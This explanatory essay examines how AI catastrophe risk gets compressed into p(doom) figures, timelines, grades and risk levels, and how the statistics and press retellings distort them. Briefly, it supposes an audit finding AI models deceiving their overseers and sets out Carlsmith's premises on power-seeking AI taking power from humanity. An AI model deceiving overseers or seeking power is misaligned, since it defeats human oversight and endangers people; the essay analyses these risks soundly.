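# Single-number summaries of AI danger and the distortions they introduce

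## Four kinds of summary: probabilities, dates, grades and risk levels

Some AI researchers, company heads and officials believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm, up to killing everyone. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. People could use powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. People disagree about how likely either outcome is, how soon it could come and how bad it would be. A full answer would take a book of scenarios and assumptions, which few people have time to read, so they mostly summarize the danger as a percentage, as a year, as a grade or the reading of a symbolic clock, or as a label such as "High" that a company gives one of its models.

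### One example of each

P(doom) is a nickname for a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CNN his figure was between 10% and 20%, and added that anybody who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner lists other estimates, including 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These figures come from individuals, often in response to an interviewer, and their audience has widened from colleagues to anyone who follows the news. The estimates differ partly because people define "doom" differently. Some mean literal extinction, while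 others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

A timeline median is the year by which a forecaster or a pooled group gives a 50% chance that some defined level of AI will have arrived. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the group's survey the year before. The 2023 estimate is now old, but survey teams and forecasting groups still produce medians in this format for those who must plan around AI, such as funders, companies and governments.

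Grades apply to companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a report card twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and it failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, which the institute addresses to policymakers and the public with the stated aim of putting reputational pressure on the companies. The institute is not neutral, since it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and several of its reviewers share that concern, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their models for others to run and modify.

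Risk levels apply to models, and the company that built the model usually assigns them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The level comes from OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards, so the first audience is OpenAI's own staff. When OpenAI explained why it had written the framework in 2023, it described a guide for spotting progress in capability and then planning its response. The public reads the levels too. In November 2026 the company released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and that only Astra is High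 for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research itself. The headline mentions only this last level. Each model has three levels and no overall one, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a long document, describes a separate set of tests for each category.

### Where the formats came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong by the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it, and suggested that frightening people might simply be good marketing. The term stayed slang among AI researchers and the forum's readers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and other senior scientists began to warn publicly about AI. Newspapers then started using the term.

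In the same exchange Tyler complained about an older summary, the Doomsday Clock, which had stood near midnight for half a century without the world ending. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, put the clock on its cover in June 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight, mainly because that looked right on the page. The clock became an indicator in 1949, when the editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

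Several later clocks copy the Doomsday Clock. One is the *AI Safety Clock*, which IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs for the public, policymakers and business leaders. Midnight stands for the point where an AI system outside human control could inflict significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight, and IMD set it at 18 after a review of developments up to March 2026.

Surveys that ask for dates are nearly as old as AI research. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled several dozen computer scientists on when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Forty years later the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers to name the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of this happening, though people quote only the 50% year.

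Risk levels are modeled on industrial safety ratings. Around 1960 the National Fire Protection Association in the United States introduced a diamond-shaped label that rates a chemical from 0 to 4 for health danger, flammability and instability, so that firefighters can quickly judge the hazards in a burning warehouse. European law on major industrial accidents sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, and places heavier duties on operators of upper-tier sites. Laboratories that handle germs use biosafety levels 1 to 4, and Anthropic said it loosely modeled the levels in its first safety framework, in 2023, on these. Site tiers and biosafety levels both come with precautions set in advance, and AI companies copied that feature along with the labels.

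### The same beliefs, several numbers

Readers need a little statistics to see how much freedom the maker of a summary has. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely versions of the next ten years and writes down how many people AI kills in each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Futures out of 100 | Deaths in each | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 300 |
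| 9 | 1 million | 90,000 |
| 1 | 1 billion | 10 million |

The first two columns give a distribution, which is the full set of possible outcomes with the probability of each. The median, or 50th percentile, is the middle value when the futures are ordered from fewest deaths to most. Here it is zero. The 95th percentile, the value that 95 of the 100 futures do not exceed, is a million. The mean is the sum of each death toll multiplied by its probability, which is about 10.1 million, and one of the 100 futures accounts for 99% of it. A newspaper could correctly report this forecast as "no deaths", using the median, or as "ten million deaths", using the mean, and readers would be unlikely to guess that both figures came from the same forecaster.

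The mean and median of a group's estimates can also differ. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%, because a minority gave very high figures.

The forecaster's p(doom) depends on how severe an outcome must be to count as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets out three bands of severity: individual and local harms, which stay contained; catastrophes, which affect about 10% of the world's population but from which humanity can recover; and existential catastrophes, which are human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Forecasting panels generally define the middle band more strictly, reserving "global catastrophe" for an event that kills 10% of the population, which is more than 800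 million people. In the table, AI causes a global catastrophe in one future out of 100, so this forecaster's p(doom) on the panels' definition is 1%. It is 10% if a million deaths are enough, and zero if doom means extinction.

Forecasters sometimes convert a probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is even odds, 1 to 1. Averaging several people's estimates as odds gives a different result from averaging them as probabilities.

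A conditional probability assumes that something else happens. Suppose AI more capable than people at nearly every task arrives in 20 of the 100 futures, and the future with a billion deaths is one of those 20. The probability of a global catastrophe given that such AI arrives is then 1 in 20, or 5%. The forecaster can say "1%" or "5%" without changing any beliefs. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several probabilities that people call p(doom), including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after superintelligence arrives, if it arrives. These could differ enormously, and two people can compare figures for some time before they notice that they have answered different questions.

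Finally, a probability can reflect chance or ignorance. An engineer who has watched thousands of identical valves may know that one in 100 fails. That 1% reflects chance, and further study will leave it roughly unchanged. Someone else may think there is a 90% chance that AI cannot cause a global catastrophe and a 10% chance that it can, and put the risk at 10% if it can. This person's overall estimate is also 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), but it mostly reflects ignorance, and a decisive experiment would move it to zero or 10%. Stated figures for p(doom) look much more like the second case. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hinton calling 10% "not unreasonable" and conceding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

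### The case for a short answer

Defenders of simple figures know most of this and still want the figures, for good reasons, one of which is accountability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasters for decades, found that many of their forecasts were too vague to be wrong. A warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis doesn't define the crisis or set a deadline. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a date and wait. Harford observes that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the forecast is the death of all humans. Tetlock is now involved in a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that partly addresses this problem by asking for forecasts of a range of losses, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and the results may help them judge the forecasts of larger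 ones. Unlike most p(doom)s, the project's forecasts specify a severity and a deadline. Its forecasters, which are themselves AI systems, put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

A stated risk level can bind a company in a similar way. Once OpenAI had rated the model Astra as Critical, its own policy required stronger safeguards. The policy would not have required anything in particular if OpenAI had only described the model as very good at hacking.

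Figures also make disagreement visible. In one debate, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, gave a p(doom) above 90%, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave one below 0.1%. Much of their disagreement over policy follows from that gap. Without the two numbers, an audience might have thought they differed about regulation. Defenders of asking for p(doom) concede that the answer provides little information, but argue that listeners need that information first.

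Grades also let readers track a company over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI 1.23 on a scale where an A is worth 4. A year later, xAI scored 0.65, while Anthropic went from 2.64 to 2.66. The institute changed its indicators in between, so small movements mean little, but a score that falls by nearly half is at least a reason to investigate. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey of companies was already affecting their internal discussions, and that more than half of them now answer it. This is the organiser's own account, and four of the nine companies did not respond.

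People remember short things, and IMD makes this argument for its clock. The school presents the clock as a way to make a complex subject understandable and to start discussions, and says explicitly that it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI.

A probability can also be used in calculations that inform decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed in 2026 to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he was unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million. A phrase such as "I'm rather concerned" cannot be used in this calculation. However, the calculation depends on the change in probability, and a p(doom) alone does not show how much anyone's work would change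 it.

### What would settle the argument

How useful such a summary is depends partly on how much it leaves out that readers need. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Their forecast could have been exactly right and the company would still have missed the laptop. Anthropic's C+ doesn't show that the company got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations against the most extreme risks. The full edition also includes written advice from the Future of Life Institute, such as that Anthropic should restore its earlier commitments to pause development, but some readers may see only the grade.

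Whether a single figure is a fair report also depends on how its maker arrived at it. The invented forecaster above had a p(doom) of 0%, 1% or 10% depending on the definition, and 5% once a condition was added. More people's choices shape real figures. Someone words the question, someone picks the people who answer it, and someone chooses the rule that pools their answers or the weights that turn dozens of indicators into a letter grade. A single figure is a fair report if reasonable choices at these steps barely change the result, but if they change it tenfold, the figure mostly reflects those choices.

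The effect of a figure also depends on what people do with it. They may act on it, argue about it, or take it for a measurement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, fears the last of these. She writes that the 10% in a warning from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Her own article shows that a figure can also change when it is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but a few lines after quoting him, Shendruk gives the deadline as 2030, about four years away instead of ten.

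## Probability theory: what one figure for catastrophe leaves out

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to get AI systems to do what their makers intend. On 8 September 2026, he posted a warning on X to support a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned to sound the alarm. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His estimate is more exact than most statements of p(doom) because it gives an event and a deadline, but it still leaves out much that a reader would need before acting on it.

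### What a bare figure omits

A single figure for catastrophe often doesn't specify which event it refers to. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined OpenAI's board, published separate estimates for several kinds of disaster. He gave about 50% to humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% each to extinction and to an AI takeover, with some overlap between the two. The 50% is the figure quoted as his p(doom). A listener who takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies will think he put extinction at 50%, two and a half times his actual estimate.

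Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also cover different periods. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, an influential early source of such estimates, dealt with risks over the coming century, while people who give a p(doom) today often mean within ten years or less. Someone who expects current methods to stall and their eventual successors to be very hard to control could consistently put the probability at 2% by 2030 and 40% by 2100.

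A figure also rests on assumptions about AI progress and policy. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a p(doom) of 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Someone who agrees but thinks there is only a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by some date should give about 10% for that date. An unconditional figure also includes a guess about what governments and companies will do, including how they will respond to announced p(doom)s.

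A single probability of extinction also leaves out lesser disasters. Two forecasters may both put extinction at 10%, but one expects all the other futures to be pleasant while the other sees a one-in-three chance of a global catastrophe that most people survive. They would want quite different preparations.

The number also doesn't show how firmly anyone holds it. Geoffrey Hinton usually answers 10% to 20%, which takes other people's opinions into account, but in 2024 he put his own independent impression above 50%. Both are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?" Harford quotes a remark that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, which is arguably more informative than either figure but can't be expressed as a percentage.

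According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Other people misunderstand it, hearing it as they would a one-in-ten chance that a plane will crash.

### Two people who both say 10%

A small calculation shows why the firmness of an estimate matters. Take two invented forecasters, Ruth and Sam, who agree on the event and the deadline and both say 10%. Suppose, for simplicity, that the true level of danger can only be zero, 10% or 50%. Ruth has worked through a large body of good evidence and is 95% sure that the level is 10%. Sam knows very little. He thinks AI is either harmless or extremely dangerous, and he gives a four-in-five chance that the level is zero and a one-in-five chance that it is 50%, which averages to 10%.

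Now an audit finds that several leading models have been deceiving their overseers. Ruth and Sam agree on how likely such a finding was at each level of danger. To apply Bayes' rule, they each multiply the probability they gave each level by the chance of the finding at that level, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| True level of danger | Chance of the finding | Ruth before | Ruth after | Sam before | Sam after |
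|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 4% | 2% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 95% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 1% | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall risk** | | **10%** | **10.6%** | **10%** | **25%** |

Sam's estimate rises to 25%, while Ruth's barely changes. Had the audit found nothing, Sam's would have fallen to about 3% and Ruth's to 9.6%. Both applied the same rule to the same finding, so neither is being stubborn or fickle.

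The difference matters to anyone who takes their advice. Suppose a government would restrict AI only if the risk were above 20%. If it relies on Sam, it should pay for the audit before it decides, because the result could change the decision. If it relies on Ruth, the audit can't change anything. The government has no means of telling which adviser it has from "10%". (Some formal methods report a pair of numbers, called Belief and Plausibility, partly for this reason.)

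Listeners tend to assume that a probability of catastrophe is based on data. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that when journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science, they take it for an expert estimate with data behind it. Hubinger presented the figure as a personal view, and it is surely much closer to an estimate without such data. Gold, a software engineer, accepts that such numbers can help technical people compare and update their beliefs.

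Ignorance may also push the figure up. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, feels that 99% confidence in "no" would be arrogant, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed, trying to be modest, overshot by a factor of 700. Some p(doom)s of 5% or 10% may come about in the same way, but AI has no equivalent of the geological record to check them against.

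### How figures change as people repeat them

On the night of Hubinger's post, three Anthropic researchers made different claims. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% over ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years, and also gave no probability. Some of the coverage merged the claims.

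Shendruk, who quoted Hubinger correctly and then changed his deadline to 2030, may have picked up the date from Coxon. Chen (2026) made the same change in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, and the headline also attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon, although a summary on the page attributes it correctly. Chen's article appeared on a minor website, but larger outlets made mistakes too. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the text but "within the decade" in the subheading, and a reader could easily take the subheading's wording to mean by 2030.

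The new deadline makes the claim much stronger. If the danger were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year and about 4% over four years. To reach 10% in four years it would have to be about 2.6% a year. (Hubinger probably doesn't think the danger is even, since his worry is about systems that don't exist yet.)

Other retellings altered the number and its conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "greater than" sign, which had made 10% a minimum. Hubinger could believe 15% or 60% without contradicting his post. Maxwell also added the condition "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's figure was for the world as he expects it to go, with whatever safeguards people actually adopt. Maxwell did keep Hubinger's qualification that the current risk is low. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says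 AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports the follow-up containing that qualification, in which Hubinger said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

Dario Amodei's figure has drifted further from what he said. In September 2025 Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him on stage for his p(doom). *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that he said "I really hate that term" and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100% and leave no room for a mediocre future, so he was presumably speaking loosely. The quoted answer doesn't mention extinction, but the article explains p(doom) as the chance that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity", so the narrower meaning was attached to his figure from the first day.

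Later accounts attached different outcomes to Amodei's estimates. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* mentions job losses and security risks in its headline, then describes the same figure as a 25% chance "of AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes a mixture of threats to societal systems, existential risks and badly misused AI. A year after the interview, Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and listed Amodei under that definition at 10% to 25%, a range Amodei had given before. OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, describes the range as the chance of "catastrophic harm if not properly regulated".

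The habit is older than the Axios interview. CryptoSlate's *'People deserve to know this threat is coming'*, apparently from 2024, described the 10% to 25% figure as the chance of extinction. Writers repeat nearly the same number across these accounts but describe the event in their own words, and their descriptions range from mass unemployment to the death of everyone.

### The case against using such figures in policy

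Careful wording would prevent most of these errors, but the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose figure supports a restriction must therefore be able to show a sceptic where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to do this and argue that none of them works for extinction by AI.

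A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers use the accident records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

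Even plentiful data may not help much in estimating the chance of extinction. In a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, the death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. titotal extends that trend to the whole human population and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, since a slight bend in the trend line could make it a thousand times smaller.

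A forecaster can also work from a tested theory, and the best example is asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests show roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and assume that a machine would need about as much to match it. This calculation is much less reliable, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

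Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is not enough reason to trust an estimate of catastrophic risk. Skill at predicting elections, they say, would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced an alien landing. They also argue mathematically that a track record is a poor test of forecasts of very rare events. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability of an event, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so badly overstates very rare events. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes about a hundred million questions before F has a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It takes about a trillion on the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

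The logarithmic result comes from comparing the small gap between F's and G's average scores with the effect of luck. G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G behave differently on only a fraction ε of questions, and on those their expected scores differ by about ε, so the average gap is about ε², or 0.0001. Luck changes the score on a single question by far more than that, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. The number of questions needed to detect the gap therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million when ε is 0.01.

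These totals depend heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both equally wherever they agree, so it cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough on either score, including about 1,000 on events rarer than 1%. A simpler check needs only 300 unrelated questions. If a forecaster says 1% on all of them and none of the events happens, the forecasts are suspicious, because that result would occur only one time in 20 if the true risks were 1%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare events undetectable. Their alien example is the better argument, because the 300 questions would be about floods and elections, and a good record on those shows little about superintelligence.

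They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also discourages estimates near zero, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. This is plausible, but they do not measure the bias, and they set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger.

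### Two replies, and how well they hold up

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write of policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible". When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what such expressions meant, they gave widely different percentages. Hickman's main example comes from Metaculus, a site where thousands of people make forecasts and where she used to work. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The pooled forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During the weeks before the invasion, one magazine called it unlikely and one broadcaster ruled it out.

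That is good evidence that forecasts of an unusual event can be useful, but it isn't evidence about forecasts of extinction. The Ukraine question had a clear definition, an answer within weeks and relevant news almost daily.

Hickman also argues that probabilities make disagreement easier to examine. In Hickman's example, one person puts extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%, and then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and is shocked, while the second had given it 80% and moves only to 10.2%. Hickman raises the first person's estimate to one in a thousand and calls this a tenfold change. It is a thousandfold change, and the rules of probability don't allow it. The new estimate could be at most one in a million divided by 1%, or one in 10,000, even if every future that ends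 in extinction included the attack. Hickman's point still holds, because a hundredfold change would also show that the two people had very different expectations about the next few years.

Bayesians reply that a probability is a degree of belief, and that people reveal something about it whenever they act. If a safety rule costs a country $10 billion and halves the risk of a catastrophe that the country would pay $10 trillion to avoid, the rule is worth its cost when the risk without it is above 0.2%. A government that weighs costs and benefits and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were lower, whether or not any minister has named a figure. The same argument applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks by how much. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their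 newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked why uncertainty should count against restrictions and not equally against leaving AI unrestricted.

Bayesians can also test whether a person's beliefs are consistent. A contributor to *AI doom and David Hume*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can consistently put the risk below 0.5% while seeing a better than 10% chance that future evidence will justify a figure above 5%. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by likelihood, and a 10% chance of a 5% estimate already contributes 0.5% to that average. Sam's beliefs pass this test because his possible estimates after the audit, 25% and about 3%, have a weighted average of 10%.

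Acting implies some probability of catastrophe, but it shows only which side of a threshold that probability is on, not a specific p(doom). The threshold depends on how burdensome the rule is, how well it works and how much the country values avoiding the catastrophe. Acting also doesn't provide the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, since a minister who acts on an unstated 5% has no more evidence than one who states it.

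Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case about the headline number, and Hickman partly concedes it when she writes that the details of people's p(doom)s matter less than finding the precursors of catastrophe. But she is right that policymakers cannot do without forecasts. Both sides want more checkable forecasts of nearer events, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly recommend forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects.

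### Objections from people who fear AI most

Lists of p(doom) estimates put Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, above 95%, but he dislikes the question. In a 2008 essay he advised against turning non-numerical reasoning into what look like numerical probabilities, because "numbers should come from numbers". More recently he has written that forcing intuitions about AI into probabilities may harm one's own mind. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, since the answer shows how they think the danger works.

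Other people in AI safety also see problems with Yudkowsky's policy question. It isn't clear whether the policy would come from one country, a treaty or the companies. Any policy also leaves some chance of extinction, so the question still depends on a probability, because the person answering has to know whether Yudkowsky wants that chance below 50% or below 1%.

Isaac King's complaint is partly tactical. Most people find explicit probabilities odd, and King thinks attaching one to an already odd claim encourages them to reject both. He also thinks a high p(doom) has become a sign of membership in the community of people who worry about AI, which gives them a reason unrelated to evidence to state one. Numbers can also distract from an argument. One LessWrong contributor leaves them out of posts because about half the comments would then be about the number.

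Some critics say an unconditional figure encourages fatalism. One reader of King's essay objected that p(doom) sounds like a constant of nature when it depends on what people do. Suppose a forecaster expects a 5% risk if countries sign a strong treaty and 30% if they don't, and thinks the treaty is 80% likely. The overall figure is 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). Another forecaster says 10% with or without a treaty. Both would give the same answer in an interview, although the first should work hard for the treaty and the second should spend the time on something else.

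Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, and then work out what deflection would achieve. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline. Without human action there is no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. "The risk if we do nothing" therefore has no clear meaning, though a forecaster can still compare two specific policies, as in the treaty example.

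Those who object that p(doom) makes people fatalistic offer no data to show that it does. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but he is describing certainty, and a figure of 10% or 25% implies that things will probably turn out well.

### What a rough figure can still do

Some AI safety researchers find it strange to discuss an AI takeover at length without saying how likely it is. In their everyday work, they mostly use conditional estimates. They compare the risk if a careful company has a three-year lead with the risk if nobody does, and choose projects accordingly. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, defends published estimates as a reference point. A newcomer can say "I am much less worried than these people" and then look for the reason.

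The most practical defence of a single figure is that even a rough one separates people who would act from people who wouldn't. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a rough 1% chance of catastrophe within a decade is enough to justify precautions. On this view it hardly matters whether the true figure is 5% or 20%, since both are far above that threshold, and only someone who puts the chance at something like one in a million can reasonably ignore the subject. Gowers has no settled estimate, but he applied a similar test to himself, asking whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he believed there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and wasn't making a big effort to reduce it.

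The defence works when the gap is that large, but it works badly in the range where most of the famous figures lie. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15% and considered herself a techno-optimist, while Hubinger's "more than 10%" caused a public panic. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning but still worked at Anthropic after Coxon left. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20% and runs an AI company. People's actions also depend on whether they think anything would help. One commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* opposes further spending on the problem, partly because so many organisations already work on it and partly because, in the commenter's view, nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet. That objection would apply whether the risk was 1% or 20%.

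## Arithmetic: how steps and opinions are combined into one figure

People who give a p(doom) in an interview rarely explain how they calculated it, but published estimates often include the calculation. It usually takes one of two forms. An analyst either splits a route to catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them, or collects estimates from several people and pools them. The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about how to set it up, and the choice can change the result tenfold.

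### Six steps to a catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the standard example of multiplying the probabilities of steps. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how to gain and keep power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. His argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, and he gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

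| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
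| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit all the premises. He told readers to hold the numbers very lightly. Low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind.

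In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new values for the premises. Modest changes to the premises can double the product. For example, six probabilities of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10.4%, and none is more than 12 points from his earlier value.

The steps do make it easier to find out why two people disagree. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned a probability to each premise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, then decided that one value was too low and moved to about 4%. Shah attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's 5% mainly to more optimism about possible remedies, and considered it tiny compared with their uncertainty.

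### What goes wrong when people multiply

A long chain of steps pushes the answer down if people avoid very high probabilities. Suppose each of six steps is 99% likely, but an analyst who doesn't want to seem overconfident never goes above 90%. The correct product is 94%, but the analyst gets 53%. With ten steps, the analyst gets 35% instead of 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith acknowledges the danger and tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

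The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of two steps toward disaster is 90% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. The probability that both steps happen is 41%, the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. Each step on its own has a probability of 50%, so simply multiplying the two gives 25%, which is too low.

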